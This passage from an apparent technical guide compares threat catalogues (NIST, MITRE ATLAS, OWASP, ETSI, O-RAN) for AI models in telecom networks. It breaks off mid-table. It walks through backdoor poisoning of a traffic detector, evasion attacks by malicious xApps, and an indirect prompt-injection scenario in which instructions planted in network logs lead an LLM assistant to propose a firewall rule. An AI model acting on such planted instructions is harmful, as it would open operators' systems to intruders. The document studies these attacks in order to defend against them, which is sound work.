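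Each attack has a code, such as NISTAML.013 for data poisoning. In June 2025, NIST reported an error on the page where the index by Vassilev and colleagues begins, and it plans to correct the error in a later revision. Teams that copy codes from the index should check them against the chapters.

### MITRE ATLAS

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) groups attack techniques by tactic. A tactic is the intruder's immediate purpose, such as getting in or stealing data, and a technique is a way to achieve it. Of the 16 tactics in the July 2026 release, 14 have counterparts in ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems. The other two, "AI Model Access" and "AI Attack Staging", are specific to AI. "AI Attack Staging" covers preparations such as training a substitute model to practise on.

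MITRE's ATLAS catalogue is growing quickly. Version 5.0.0 had 15 tactics, 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques (MITRE, *Updates*, 2025). MITRE added a sixteenth tactic, "Lateral Movement", in October 2025, partly because AI agents often have more permissions than ordinary users, which makes them useful to attackers trying to reach other systems. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that a project with 16 organisations produced more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques, and that ATLAS moved to monthly releases. Verizon Business was the only telecom operator among the 16. Because ATLAS changes so often, a threat model that cites it should give the release as well as the code.

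MITRE gives each technique a maturity label based on the evidence for it. "Feasible" means the technique has worked in research, "Demonstrated" means the evidence is stronger, and "Realized" means real attackers have used it. MITRE classes training-data poisoning as "Realized" and inferring whose data was in a training set as only "Feasible".

These labels help set priorities, but they cover all industries together. Model extraction is also "Realized", but MITRE describes an attacker who queries the model repeatedly, which Kumar considers rarely possible at a base station. An operator that ranked its threats by the MITRE label alone would rank extraction too high for a handover model. The label is a better guide for a customer chatbot on the open internet.

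### FiGHT and the OWASP lists

MITRE's FiGHT (5G Hierarchy of Threats) covers the mobile network itself. MITRE (2022) launched it with the US Department of Defense so organisations could assess the confidentiality, integrity and availability of 5G networks and the devices and applications that use them. Like ATLAS, it consists of tactics and techniques. *Threat Modeling for O-RAN Cyber Risk, Governance, and Accountability* describes it as one of two popular frameworks for 5G threats, along with the O-RAN ALLIANCE's threat list.

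A telecom team needs both MITRE catalogues because an attack on a network's AI model usually involves both the network and the model. FiGHT covers how an attacker might take over a phone or a core network function, and ATLAS covers what the attacker could then do to the model. The team has to connect the two itself, which requires a data-flow diagram of its own network.

OWASP publishes much shorter lists, written mainly for developers, with separate top tens for machine learning (2023), language-model applications (2025) and agents (for 2026). The machine-learning list includes data poisoning, model theft and the manipulation of inputs. The language-model list starts with prompt injection and also covers "excessive agency", where an application has more functions, permissions or freedom to act than its job requires. The agent list adds problems such as an attacker changing an agent's goal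 or misusing its tools. A team can easily go through ten items in a design meeting, but if it uses only these lists, it will miss the variants that NIST distinguishes.

### One poisoned detector in five catalogues

Suppose an operator's NWDAF has a model that flags phones and other devices taking part in denial-of-service attacks. The operator retrains it every month and labels all traffic as normal unless somebody has reported an attack. An attacker controls several hundred hacked security cameras with mobile connections. For weeks, the cameras send short bursts of traffic that are too small to cause trouble but follow a distinctive rhythm. The retrained model learns to treat this rhythm as normal, and the attacker then uses the same rhythm in a real attack.

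Poisoning is a plausible threat. Vassilev and colleagues cite research that poisoned models for detecting anomalies in network traffic. ETSI cites work by Nguyen and others in which models trained on poisoned data performed their intended task well but consistently ignored the attacker's pattern.

| Catalogue | Closest entry | What the team gets from it |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 100-2 | Clean-label backdoor (NISTAML.021) | The attacker's goal and the capabilities needed |
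| ATLAS | Training Data Poisoning (AML.T0020) | The place of the attack in a longer intrusion, and a maturity label |
| FiGHT | Techniques against 5G devices and networks | Possible ways to gain control of the devices |
| OWASP | Data poisoning, in the machine-learning list | A short reminder for developers |
| ETSI | Poisoning under "anomaly detection" | The use in telecom and the effect on monitoring |

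Under NIST's classification, the attack is a backdoor because the attacker can use the cameras to put the same pattern in both the training data and the later input. It is "clean-label" because the operator assigns the labels. If a technician inside the operator marked attack traffic as normal, the entry would be ordinary backdoor poisoning (NISTAML.023). If the attacker only wanted to make the detector useless, it would be data poisoning for availability (NISTAML.013). These distinctions affect the choice of control, since stricter access rights could stop the technician but not an attack through the cameras.

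The wording of ATLAS fits the technician better than the cameras. MITRE's current entry covers manipulation of "feedback and data-collection processes", which is broad enough for both, but the only routes it describes are access to the training pipeline and a compromised supply chain. An attack through the cameras needs neither, because they are customers' devices and the operator collects their traffic as it would any other customer's. A differently worded version on another MITRE site, *Poison Training Data*, is narrower still and mentions only changes to the data or its labels.

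The catalogues also differ in how they classify a data set that is already poisoned when it arrives. MITRE's *Data* places it under supply-chain compromise and gives the example of an attacker changing the labels from an outside labelling service. ETSI also counts it as poisoning. NIST's index for predictive systems lists only model poisoning under supply-chain attacks, although this is the page with the reported error.

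ETSI names no mitigation for this attack in its passage on anomaly detection. The operator could keep a set of known attack traffic out of the training data and replay it after each retraining to check that the system still detects it, but this would test only for patterns already in the set. Limiting how much any group of similar devices contributes to the training data would also help against a rhythm that is not in the set.

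### ETSI's report on telecom uses

Unlike the general catalogues, ETSI's telecom report, TR 104 051 (June 2025), starts from the tasks AI performs for an operator. It groups them into three phases that network engineers already use. Day 0 is planning a new network, Day 1 is deploying it, including the supply chains, and Day 2 is operating and maintaining it until it closes down.

Nearly all the uses belong to Day 2. The main exception is automated network design, where language models turn business goals into technical requirements on Day 0 and write configuration files on Day 1. An attacker who plants a backdoor in the design on Day 0 can exploit it years later.

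The phases follow the life cycle of the network and cover little of a model's life cycle. If an operator retrains its detector every month, poisoning the training data and feeding deceptive inputs to the finished model both happen on Day 2, so the team needs NIST's stages to tell the two attacks apart.

ETSI groups the uses into system monitoring, intelligent networks and managed services. Root-cause identification and predictive maintenance appear in the first two groups with almost the same text, so the table below lists them once.

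| Use | Attacks that ETSI describes | Mitigations that ETSI names |
|---|---|---|
| *System monitoring* | | |
| Anomaly detection | Small changes to measurements or logs; poisoned training data; instructions hidden in logs | None |
| Root-cause identification | Poisoning that causes a wrong diagnosis, perhaps to distract staff from another attack | Training with adversarial examples |
| Predictive maintenance | Poisoning or altered signals that cause false alarms or hide real failures | Robust training; combining several models |
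| *Intelligent networks* | | |
| Self-healing | Poisoning that leads to repairs with a weakness left open; generated code with vulnerabilities | Sandboxing; detection of malicious prompts |
| Handovers and load balancing | Altered inputs that send phones to worse cells; a hidden trigger that overloads certain cells | The same as for predictive maintenance |
| Automated network design | Theft of plans through captured prompts; false data; insecure code that enters the operator's software pipeline | Removing sensitive content from prompts, for the theft only |
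| *Managed services* | | |
| Sorting trouble tickets | Prompt injection that leaks data or produces false answers | Cleaning prompts; answering from retrieved documents |
| Predicting which customers will leave | Altered data that makes the forecast too optimistic | The same as for predictive maintenance |
| Keeping service guarantees | All attacks on the systems it combines | All mitigations for those systems |

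ETSI's account of consequences is the most useful part. ETSI notes, for example, that some jurisdictions may treat a chatbot's answer to a customer like official documentation, so a false answer about a refund could bind the operator. A general catalogue of attacks on language models would be unlikely to include this.

ETSI also suggests a separate test bed for training and evaluating new models, since telecom networks are critical infrastructure. A model that keeps learning in service also needs continuous evaluation outside the test bed. This advice appears in the description of how operators build models, so a reader who goes straight to the mitigations will miss it.

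### Weak points in ETSI's report

An operator could use ETSI's report to start a threat model but should not base a budget on it. The report sets no requirements and gives no likelihood or severity for any attack, so it lists a misleading forecast of customer departures alongside a self-healing system that installs vulnerable code without ranking them.

Part of ETSI's evidence comes from outside telecom. For several uses, ETSI relies on a general study in which small, smooth changes to a signal caused time-series models to misclassify it. Another source examines attacks on log analysis. ETSI cites work by Nguyen and others as evidence for the poisoned detector but omits it from the list of references, so readers can't easily check it.

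The time-series result may not carry over to network data. An attacker can freely change each value in an isolated signal, but the values in a traffic record must be consistent with each other. For example, a device can't send a gigabyte in ten packets. Vassilev and colleagues describe two studies of network-security models in which attacks designed for freely adjustable data produced impossible records when applied directly. Attacks adapted to these restrictions did work, so the threat to telecom is real, but the operator needs to test it with changes that a phone or base station could cause.

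Such tests should include crude attacks too. Vassilev and colleagues also report that attackers of a commercial phishing-page detector cropped, masked or blurred images instead of using optimised changes. The equivalent for a handover model might be a group of phones that all report the same implausibly strong cell.

Some of ETSI's mitigations also don't match the attacks they are listed against. For example, ETSI recommends including adversarial examples in training to prevent the poisoning of root-cause models. In NIST's taxonomy, adversarial training is a defence against evasion, and it depends on correct labels. If an attacker has labelled a failing power supply as a software fault, adding adversarial examples based on that record may only reinforce the wrong diagnosis. The operator would do better to check where the labels came from.

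In its passage on trouble tickets, ETSI suggests that a language model could summarise the solution to a closed ticket, publish it as a recommended procedure, and feed it back into the AI model for later answers. It names prompt cleaning and retrieval from documents as the main defences against malicious tickets. A team could find a gap in these defences by following the data. If an attacker gets a false solution into one ticket, the model may publish it, and retrieval will then deliver it to other customers as trusted material. A member of staff should approve each summary before it enters the collection.

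### A log-reading assistant with hidden instructions

ETSI describes two uses of language models that an operator might reasonably combine. In one, a model reads the text logs of network functions to find the cause of a fault. In the other, a model proposes a "course of action", which can include configuration changes and code. If it consists entirely of such changes, an orchestration system (software that coordinates changes across the network) could apply it without human involvement.

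An attacker could exploit this combination in four steps:

1. The attacker sends the network a malformed call-setup message. A field that should name the phone's software contains a sentence written like an engineer's note. It explains that the fault is well known and that the fix is to allow management traffic from a certain address.
2. The network function rejects the message and copies the field into its error log. The attacker repeats this until the errors look like a serious fault.
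3. The assistant reads the log, takes the sentence as guidance, and proposes a new firewall rule.
4. The orchestration system applies the rule, and the attacker can now reach the management system.

The attacker needs no access to the log server and no knowledge of the model. NIST's entry for this is indirect prompt injection (NISTAML.015), which appears under availability, integrity and privacy because the hidden instruction can be used to attack any of the three. ATLAS lists LLM Prompt Injection (AML.T0051) and AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning (AML.T0099). MITRE also warns that either can make an agent waste money on unnecessary or endless tool calls (AML.T0034.002), which it labels "Feasible". In OWASP's language-model list, prompt injection covers the third step and excessive agency covers the fourth. For the first step, the team would use FiGHT or its own knowledge of the signalling.

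ETSI mentions instructions hidden in logs under anomaly detection but offers no defence there. Under self-healing, it suggests sandboxing and detecting malicious prompts. Sandboxing runs generated code in an isolated environment, which could reveal code that crashes or attacks other software. The firewall rule would pass because it is valid and works as written, even though it lets the wrong person in. A prompt detector might catch an obvious command to ignore earlier instructions, but the attacker's sentence here looks much like the notes engineers leave in logs every day.

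The operator should therefore assume that some hidden instructions will get through, and design the system so that they can't do much:

- The assistant can read logs and submit proposals, but it has no password or key for changing the network.
- It can propose only certain types of change, such as restarting a function or adjusting a capacity setting within fixed limits. Firewall rules, user accounts and logging settings are off the list.
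- An ordinary program, which never reads the logs, checks each proposal against these limits and rejects anything else.
- An engineer approves changes that affect many subscribers and sees the log lines behind the proposal, with text from outside the network clearly marked.
- The orchestration system applies a change to a small part of the network first and reverses it if service gets worse.

The *Mobile Telecom Security Landscape Blog* (2024) from GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, lists prompt injection as a threat and least privilege among the existing controls that help against AI-related attacks. Least privilege means giving each user or program only the rights it needs. The first two limits apply this idea, and they stop the attack above even if the language model treats everything in the planted note as true.

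These controls don't stop every attack. A hidden instruction could cause the assistant to propose restarting a healthy function at the busiest hour, because restarts are on the list of allowed actions. A cap on restarts and a ban during peak hours would reduce the damage. Human approval is weaker protection than it seems, since an engineer who has accepted two hundred sensible proposals may not read the next one closely. Even an assistant that can't change anything can give a false diagnosis that keeps staff busy while the attacker works elsewhere.

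The team can test these limits by planting harmless instructions in copies of real logs. Cunningham and Dotter describe early playbooks for simulating prompt injection attacks on company chatbots, with code that lets the tester choose the model. An operator would have to adapt them to its log formats and to the fields that outsiders can fill. The operator should test the checking program separately by submitting forbidden changes directly to it, so that a cautious answer from the language model doesn't hide a fault in the program.

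## What an attacker can reach in a real network

An attack in a catalogue matters to an operator only if someone can carry it out on the operator's network. If researchers fooled a model nine times out of ten by editing its input directly, that success rate is weak evidence of what a subscriber with a modified phone could do.

### Access, knowledge and capability

Access is what an attacker can read, change or query. Knowledge is what the attacker knows about the model and its data, and capability is what the attacker can do with that access and knowledge in the time available. Someone who has stolen a handover model's file knows the model completely but can't mislead it without some influence over its input. A phone's owner constantly has that influence but usually knows nothing about the model.

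In *Adversarial Machine Learning Threat Analysis and Remediation in Open Radio Access Network* (2022; peer-reviewed journal version 2025), Habler, Bitton and colleagues from Ben-Gurion University and Deutsche Telekom worked out what different parties could reach in an open RAN. They distinguish attackers who see the model's confidence in each possible answer from those who see only the final decision. Confidence scores are more useful to an attacker because they show whether altering the input is working before the answer changes.

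| Party | Access | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of a phone | The phone's own signals and reports; the effect of the decision | The model's task and the kind of raw data it uses |
| Developer of the application that acts on the model's output | The model's answers with confidence scores | The task |
| Developer of the component that runs the model | Processed inputs and confidence scores | Processed inputs and the model's settings |
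| Developer of the component that trains the model | The training data | The training data and the model's settings |
| Supplier of the hardware or container software | Everything above | Everything above |

What an attacker can reach also depends on where the model's parts run. Habler and colleagues describe five ways to divide these parts among the two RICs and the base station's own units. In one, all the parts run in the base station's units, so an attacker who takes over either RIC gains no advantage in attacking the model. In another, the near-real-time RIC holds the training data.

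Habler and colleagues also list outside suppliers of data or models, but describe them inconsistently. In the text, such a supplier has full control of the training set and the model, while in the table it has no more control than a phone. An operator should follow the text, since a company that trained the model knows it.

The labels "white-box" and "black-box" don't specify an attacker's access precisely enough. *Analysis of the vulnerability of machine learning regression models to adversarial attacks* (2025), which uses data from 5G networks, describes a black-box attacker as one who can test a finished model, which a subscriber cannot do. A threat model should therefore state what the attacker can see and change, and how often.

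### Atli's case, premise by premise

In April 2026, the researcher Atli argued that most published attacks on machine-learning models do not carry over to base stations. The case has four premises:

1. The attacker can't query the model.
2. The attacker can influence the input only through valid protocol messages.
3. The attacker has very little time.
4. The base station is physically closed.

Many attacks depend on trial and error, in which the attacker sends an input, reads the answer, adjusts the input and tries again. The first premise excludes this, and a base station doesn't let outsiders query it this way. A phone sends its measurements, and the network either moves it to another cell or leaves it where it is. That decision may also depend on how busy the cells are, so the attacker can't easily tell whether the latest false report made any difference. Kumar's framework for the RAN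 treats queries in much the same way.

By contrast, *ML-Enabled Open RAN* (2026), a survey, claims that the openness of O-RAN lets attackers with network access send large numbers of queries to deployed models and extract their parameters or copy their behaviour. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because "network access" can mean very different things. An application running on a RIC may well be able to see a neighbouring model's inputs and outputs, while a phone with a SIM card can reach only the radio side of the network.

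In a real network, a phone can only fill in the fields that the protocol provides, whereas an attacker in a laboratory can add a tiny amount to every number the model receives. If a field holds whole decibels, for example, a change of 0.3 dB may be lost in rounding. Some of the model's inputs, such as the load on a neighbouring cell, don't come from the phone at all.

Attackers who work by radio also face reflections and interference, which change their signal on its way to the receiver, so the model does not get exactly what they sent. Simulated attacks often leave this out. The obstacle is serious but can be overcome. *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps* (Gajjar, Khoja and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work by Liu and others, who misled wireless classifiers with specially shaped radio signals and without access to the system's internals.

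A valid message can still contain false data, because the protocol can check that a signal-strength value fits its field but not that the phone measured it. The second premise therefore rules out many finely tuned changes, but an attacker can still report false values.

Research on the 5G core supports this distinction. *SAGE-5GC* (2026) gives guidelines for evaluating models that detect anomalies in core network traffic. It starts from malicious control-plane traffic and considers attackers who subtly alter the traffic's features while still following the protocol. It also criticises most existing evaluations for relying on assumptions that real deployments rarely meet. Anomaly detection is one of the NWDAF's jobs, so an operator can use this approach to test an NWDAF model, but the operator would still have to find out which traffic features reach its model and which of those an outsider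 can change.

The third premise is that the attacker can calculate a false input for the current situation in time. Two seconds is too slow for a near-real-time RIC, but an attacker has minutes or hours against slower functions such as energy saving.

The fourth premise best fits a conventional base station, where the model runs inside the vendor's equipment and an outsider can't connect a cable and read the memory. But locking the base station doesn't protect the management system, where the model may have been trained, or the ordinary server where, in an open RAN, the model may run in a RAN intelligent controller (RIC).

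Together, the premises give good reason to doubt that a subscriber or other outsider could steer a model in a conventional base station with finely calculated inputs. They give much less reason to doubt an attack by someone who changes the training data, prepares the attack elsewhere, or already has software inside the operator's systems.

### Poisoning without queries

An attacker can poison a model without querying it, by getting false reports into its training data. Habler and colleagues note two weaknesses in the traffic-steering system they examined: it doesn't check measurements for this kind of manipulation, and its models learn from newly collected data to stay accurate.

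Timing offers no protection here either, since the attacker has until the next retraining. The attacker is still limited to valid messages and still gets no feedback. The lack of feedback makes the attack harder than it sounds, because without queries the attacker doesn't know how many false reports are enough, how the operator filters them, or whether last week's retraining used them.

The specific attack that Habler and colleagues describe also requires detailed knowledge of the model, because it uses the model's internal calculations to choose the most damaging false samples. They give no test results for it. An attacker without that knowledge could send many similar false samples, with no assurance that they would work and a greater risk of discovery.

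Habler and colleagues cite a study in which removing suspicious samples from the training data made a model 10% more robust but reduced its accuracy by 1 to 3% and made training take five times as long. An operator that retrains overnight would have to check whether training still finishes by morning.

Apruzzese, Vladimirov and colleagues (2022) argue in *Wild Networks* that 5G is exposed to a type of attack that existing threat models could not express. Their argument counts against any threat model that considers only attackers who can query the model.

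### A phone against a traffic-steering model

Habler and colleagues' experiment is the closest match to Atli's case because it tested evasion by a phone. They used the "Cherry" release of O-RAN SC's open-source software. In its traffic-steering function, one application collects measurements, a second detects phones with unusually poor service, and a third determines whether to move them to another cell. The researchers attacked the second application's model, a random forest that combines the votes of many decision trees to class a phone's signal as excellent, good, average or poor.

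The attacker in this scenario owns a phone, can change its behaviour, knows roughly what the model does, and can see which cell serves the phone. The attacker wants the phone to get good service while appearing to have poor service. Enough such phones could overwhelm staff with alerts and cause needless handovers, which use up network resources.

The attack started from a poor signal and an excellent one, and searched for one between them that the model misclassified. It found a signal that the model classed as poor, although it was excellent by the experts' thresholds. Habler and colleagues show this one case and say an attacker could repeat the process to generate many more. They don't report a success rate.

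The result shows that the model had a weak spot. It doesn't show that a phone could find it, for several reasons:

- The software worked only offline, with a fixed data set from a simulator. No phone sent a signal and no handover took place.
- Both starting signals came from the training set, which a phone's owner would not normally have. The owner could record similar signals, but would have to guess how the model classed them.
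- The search needs the model's answer at each step. A real phone would learn only whether its serving cell had changed, and would have to wait to find out.
- The model's inputs include the load on the cell and the share of radio resources that the phone receives. A phone can influence these, but it can't set them to any value it likes.

Atli's first two premises therefore hold up well against this experiment. An operator could test them properly by using a modified phone in a shielded room with a live copy of the traffic-steering function, and counting how many attempts the attacker needs to cause the first unnecessary handover.

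### What the risk tool rewards

Habler and colleagues also built a risk-assessment tool. The user chooses an attacker and a deployment, rates how harmful each type of attack would be, and answers questions such as where the training data comes from and how easily someone could alter it. The tool turns the answers into scores. For each attack technique, it calculates:

Risk = effectiveness × impact × likelihood

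Effectiveness runs from 0 to 1 and comes from earlier research on the technique. The user rates impact on a scale that goes up to 10. Likelihood is the average of the attacker's scores, each between 0 and 1, for the capabilities the technique requires.

In the worked example, the attacker is a malicious phone and the target is traffic steering. These are four of the results:

| Technique | Effectiveness | Likelihood | Risk at an impact of 10 |
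|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning with full knowledge of the model | 1.0 | 0.790 | 7.90 |
| Evasion with full knowledge of the model | 1.0 | 0.729 | 7.29 |
| Evasion through a substitute model | 0.8 | 0.657 | 5.26 |
| Evasion using only the model's decisions | 0.5 | 0.729 | 3.64 |

The two highest scores go to attacks that require full knowledge of the model, even though the attacker is a phone. The tool assumes that the phone's owner can get the model because O-RAN is open and someone might download the model from a repository. This may be fair for the open-source demonstration, but a commercial vendor can follow O-RAN's open interfaces and still keep its models secret. In Habler and colleagues' own table of attackers, a phone does not have full knowledge of the model.

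Averaging the scores can also overstate the risk of an attack that the attacker can't carry out. The likelihood of 0.729 for full-knowledge evasion is an average of seven scores, including a 1 for access to the model. If that score fell to 0, the average would still be 0.59 and the risk 5.9, even though the phone could no longer carry out the attack. The tool does give a zero to attacks that need confidence scores, which a phone can't see, but the published formula contains no such rule. A team using the tool should set the likelihood to zero whenever the attacker lacks an essential capability.

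The impact ratings need similar care, because the risk score of 7.29 for evasion assumes that the model gives wrong outputs for every input. Evasion normally affects only the inputs that the attacker has altered. The team rated the harm for those at 6 out of 10, which lowers the risk to 4.37. The tool is still useful as a record, because teams using it must write down why they think an attack is easy. Another team can then challenge a single answer instead of the whole ranking.

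### Malicious applications on the controllers

Open RAN can put an attacker closer to the model. xApps and rApps from different companies may run on the same controller and share its data. A malicious application, or a legitimate one that an attacker has tampered with at the supplier, can therefore run alongside the model the attacker wants to mislead. The attacker then doesn't need to send a radio signal or break into the base station.

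*Experimental Study of Adversarial Attacks on ML-based xApps in O-RAN* (Sapavath et al., 2023) tested this with a malicious xApp from a hypothetical outside vendor. The target was an xApp that recognises radio interference, and small changes to its input greatly reduced its accuracy. The study used a synthetic 5G data set to estimate the effect on network capacity and data loss. *System-level Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Intelligence in O-RAN* (Chiejina et al., 2024) describes an attack on the same kind of xApp by an attacker with full knowledge of its model. That assumption is the easiest part of the experiment to dispute, because few vendors would give their model to a competitor.

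Gajjar and colleagues removed it with a malicious application that watches the victim model's inputs and outputs and uses them to train a substitute. The application then works out which changes fool the substitute and applies them to the victim's input. *The energetic cost of mitigating AI attacks in cellular networks* (2026) describes the same method for an attacker who sees only a model's output. The attacker approximates the real model, then transfers the attack to it. This weakens Atli's first premise considerably, because the attacker learns by watching and never has to send a query.

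The attacker still needs a great deal of access. Gajjar and colleagues assume that the application can read the victim's inputs and answers and write to the data that the victim uses. They argue that overly broad or badly configured permissions could allow this. The experiments start after such a failure, so they measure the damage it could do but not how often it happens.

The first target was again the interference xApp, this time on a test network that transmitted real LTE and 5G signals. The xApp uses either images of the radio spectrum or performance figures to detect uplink jamming. The main obstacle was the time needed to calculate a separate change for each image. This took about 1.4 seconds with one substitute model and 4 seconds with another, so 64.5% and 87.5% of the images respectively passed through unaltered. This is good evidence for Atli's third premise.

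The researchers avoided the delay by computing in advance a single change that works on most inputs, based on 350 observed predictions. Applying it takes almost no time, so the deadline no longer protects the model. A defender who relies on tight timing therefore needs to consider when the attacker does the calculation, as well as how long it takes.

The second target was an rApp that saves power by switching capacity cells on and off, much like the switch-off model described earlier. Gajjar and colleagues trained and attacked it with 40 days of load data from a real city's network, recorded every 15 minutes. Here the attacker wanted a particular wrong answer. The table shows the results for both targets when the changes were prepared in advance, using the most effective substitute for each.

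| Strength of the change | Accuracy of the interference xApp | Power-saving rApp gives any wrong answer | Power-saving rApp gives the attacker's chosen answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 99.4% | 7.5% | 1.2% |
| 0.1 | 98.8% | 25.2% | 14.6% |
| 0.2 | 89.2% | 34.6% | 11.4% |
| 0.3 | 74.5% | 49.8% | 20.9% |
| 0.5 | 37.3% | 90.0% | 68.8% |

Weak changes barely affected the interference xApp. The attack became serious only at higher strengths, where a check on the incoming data is more likely to detect it. The researchers count an accuracy below 50% as a success, because guessing between two answers would be right half the time. It was easier to make the rApp give wrong answers, but at a strength of 0.2 the attacker got the intended answer only about one time in nine.

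Both attacks degraded network performance, but they were tested only in small set-ups. When the attack misled the interference xApp, the test network stopped adapting its transmissions to the jamming, so errors rose and throughput fell. This attacker needs a jammer near the base station as well as an application on the controller. The rApp attack, run on a commercial network emulator, switched off two of six capacity cells at a busy hour. Their users moved to the coverage cell, and throughput dropped suddenly.

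Even the slower rApp leaves too little time to prepare a separate change for every input in a large network. Preparing changes for 500 inputs took almost 30 minutes, so an attacker could handle about 250 in a 15-minute interval, too few for a city with thousands of cells. A single change prepared in advance again avoids this problem. Watching 500 decisions beforehand is also feasible. At one decision every 15 minutes, it would take just over five days at a single site, and much less if the application could watch many sites.

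Gajjar and colleagues also tried two defences, chosen because they don't slow the model down. One was adversarial training, and the other was defensive distillation, which trains a second model on the first one's outputs to make small changes less effective. Adversarial training helped more against the interference attack, but neither defence stopped an attacker who made larger changes. The defenders in this test trained with the same type of substitute model that the attacker used, an advantage they would rarely have in practice. *ML-Enabled Open RAN* warns that a model can adapt too closely to the attacks it has trained on and become weaker against new ones.

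These results are strong evidence against the claim that attacks can't reach models in an open RAN, but they come from tests of classifiers in systems that the researchers set up themselves. Gajjar and colleagues leave traffic steering and models that learn by trial and error to later work. The next defences they prefer are also outside the model: checks on the shared data, monitoring of applications after installation, and regular permission reviews.

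An attacker can do harm by reading data without changing it. Gajjar and colleagues describe a separate experiment by Ganiyu and others in which an authorised customer of the near-real-time RIC's analytics passed them to a jammer. The jammer could then transmit only when it would do the most damage, and was nearly as effective as constant jamming but used much less energy. No model made a mistake in this attack, so a threat model limited to wrong predictions would not cover it.

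### Intruders in the operator's systems

Atli's fourth premise is that outsiders are kept away from the equipment, but an attacker can enter through the operator's own systems and act as an insider. Official accounts of the Salt Typhoon intrusions show that this is realistic for telecom. In November 2024, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA jointly reported that hackers affiliated with the Chinese government had compromised the networks of several telecom companies. The hackers stole customers' call records, gained access to the private communications of a limited number of people, and copied information that US law-enforcement agencies had requested under court orders.

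A joint advisory by US and allied agencies in August 2025 describes the methods of Chinese state-sponsored groups whose activity partly overlaps with Salt Typhoon. The groups attack operators' large backbone routers and edge routers, then alter them to keep long-term access. Locking a base station does not prevent these attacks. The groups have had considerable success with vulnerabilities that were already public.

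Neither document describes an attack on a machine-learning model. Whether an intruder who controls a router can also control a RIC or a store of training data depends on how the operator separates its systems, who can log in to them, and whether it encrypts and signs what passes between them. The evidence justifies treating a long-term intruder as a plausible attacker in the threat model, but not assuming that the intruder has full access to every model.

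Gajjar and colleagues cite a malware attack on SK Telecom that leaked 26.96 million records of user data, a breach at NTT Com that exposed information about nearly 18,000 organisations, and a configuration error at Virgin Media O2 that revealed the locations of customers' devices. In all three cases the harm was to data. An intruder who could also alter such data could poison a model, but reading is the more common result, and a team should record reading and altering separately.

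An operator can test this by taking each account that can reach a model, its inputs or its training data, and assuming that an intruder controls it. An intruder who can only read load figures can learn about the network and perhaps train a substitute model. One who can write those figures can evade the model, and can also poison it if the same figures are later used for training. An intruder who can replace the model doesn't need evasion or poisoning.

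### A certified tolerance for handovers

Small errors in the input, whether or not an attacker causes them, can change a model's decision. Atli's idea of a certified tolerance addresses this with a proof that the decision for a given input will stay the same if the error is within a stated limit.

Take a simple handover model that moves a phone when the neighbouring cell's signal is at least 3 dB stronger than the current cell's. Call this advantage *m*. The reported advantage may be off by up to 2 dB in either direction, so the true value lies between *m* − 2 and *m* + 2. The decision has a certificate if the whole range lies on one side of the threshold:

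- If *m* + 2 < 3, the phone stays, whatever the error.
- If *m* − 2 ≥ 3, the phone moves, whatever the error.

| Reported advantage | Possible true values | Decision | Certified? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 dB | −1.5 to 2.5 dB | Stay | Yes |
| 1.5 dB | −0.5 to 3.5 dB | Stay | No |
| 4 dB | 2 to 6 dB | Move | No |
| 5.5 dB | 3.5 to 7.5 dB | Move | Yes |

The decision holds for a reading of 0.5 dB but may change for a reading of 1.5 dB, because an error of 1.5 dB or more in the wrong direction would hide that the phone should move. The decision at 1.5 dB may still be right, but without a certificate the base station can't rule out a different one.

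All readings from 1 dB to just under 5 dB fall into this uncertain band. A phone moving gradually from one cell to the next passes through it, so the base station has no certificate just when the handover decision matters. The base station could wait for another report or return to a fixed rule, but if it waits too long, the call may drop. Raising the tolerance makes the certificate cover larger errors but leaves fewer readings certified.

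A real model has many inputs and no single visible threshold, so the developer would need a method such as formal verification or randomised smoothing. Smoothing gives a guarantee that holds with high probability, but it runs the model many times for each input, which may take too long for a near-real-time loop. Gajjar and colleagues left smoothing out of their tests because they wanted defences that added nothing to the model's response time.

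The choice of 2 dB also needs to be justified. The advantage is the difference between two measurements, one for each cell, so if each can be off by 2 dB, the difference can be off by 4 dB. The reading of 0.5 dB would then no longer be certified, because the true value could be as high as 4.5 dB.

The guarantee covers honest errors and attackers who stay within the limit, but an attacker who controls a phone has no reason to stay within it. Suppose the true advantage is 0.5 dB and the phone reports 6 dB. The base station calculates a range of 4 to 8 dB and certifies the decision to move the phone. The certificate is mathematically correct, but the phone still ends up in the wrong cell. To detect the false value, the base station needs other evidence, such as reports from nearby phones.

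The certificate doesn't show that the model is right either. If poisoning has raised the model's threshold from 3 dB to 8 dB, a phone with a reported advantage of 5.5 dB stays where it is. A 2 dB error wouldn't change that decision, so the bad decision gets a certificate. The operator has to check the model against trusted test cases before relying on any tolerance.

Finally, the certificate applies to one decision at a time, so five hundred phones could each receive a certified decision to move to the same cell and together overload it. A separate limit on how many phones the base station moves to a cell per minute would reduce that damage, even if every phone had lied about its signal.

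## The O-RAN ALLIANCE threat model and its controls for machine learning

An operator of an open RAN can base its threat model on the one that WG11, the O-RAN ALLIANCE's security work group, maintains for the whole architecture. WG11 maintains a threat report and separate specifications for requirements and controls, security protocols, and tests. These documents are intended to lead from an asset to a threat, a risk rating, a requirement, and finally a test of whether a product meets that requirement.

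The O-RAN ALLIANCE's *O-RAN Security Threat Modeling and Risk Assessment* (2025) contains no requirements, so WG11 changed it from a technical specification to a technical report, and only the specifications can bind a vendor. Version 5, which WG11 finished in December 2024, has the scoring method and 37 threats to machine learning. Version 8 followed in February 2026 and version 9 in July 2026.

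### From assets to threats

WG11 gives each asset a code. These matter most for machine learning:

- the database of readings from xApps and base stations (ASSET-D-10)
- training and test data (ASSET-D-25)
- the trained model (ASSET-D-26)
- the model's prediction results (ASSET-D-27)
- the behaviour of the machine-learning system, including data collection, retraining and deployment (ASSET-D-28)
- the xApps and rApps that contain models (ASSET-C-12)
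- the software of the near-real-time RIC (ASSET-C-02) and the non-real-time RIC (ASSET-C-11)

Each threat then gets an identifier, a description, a type (usually a STRIDE category), the property it harms and the assets it affects. Some entries also list vulnerabilities. For altered model parameters, these include weak access controls and poor logging.

The table lists the threats in version 5. Every identifier begins with "T-AIML-", and WG11 rates all 37 threats as High severity. "Controllers" means the software of both RICs.

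| Identifier | Threat | Assets affected | Likelihood | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
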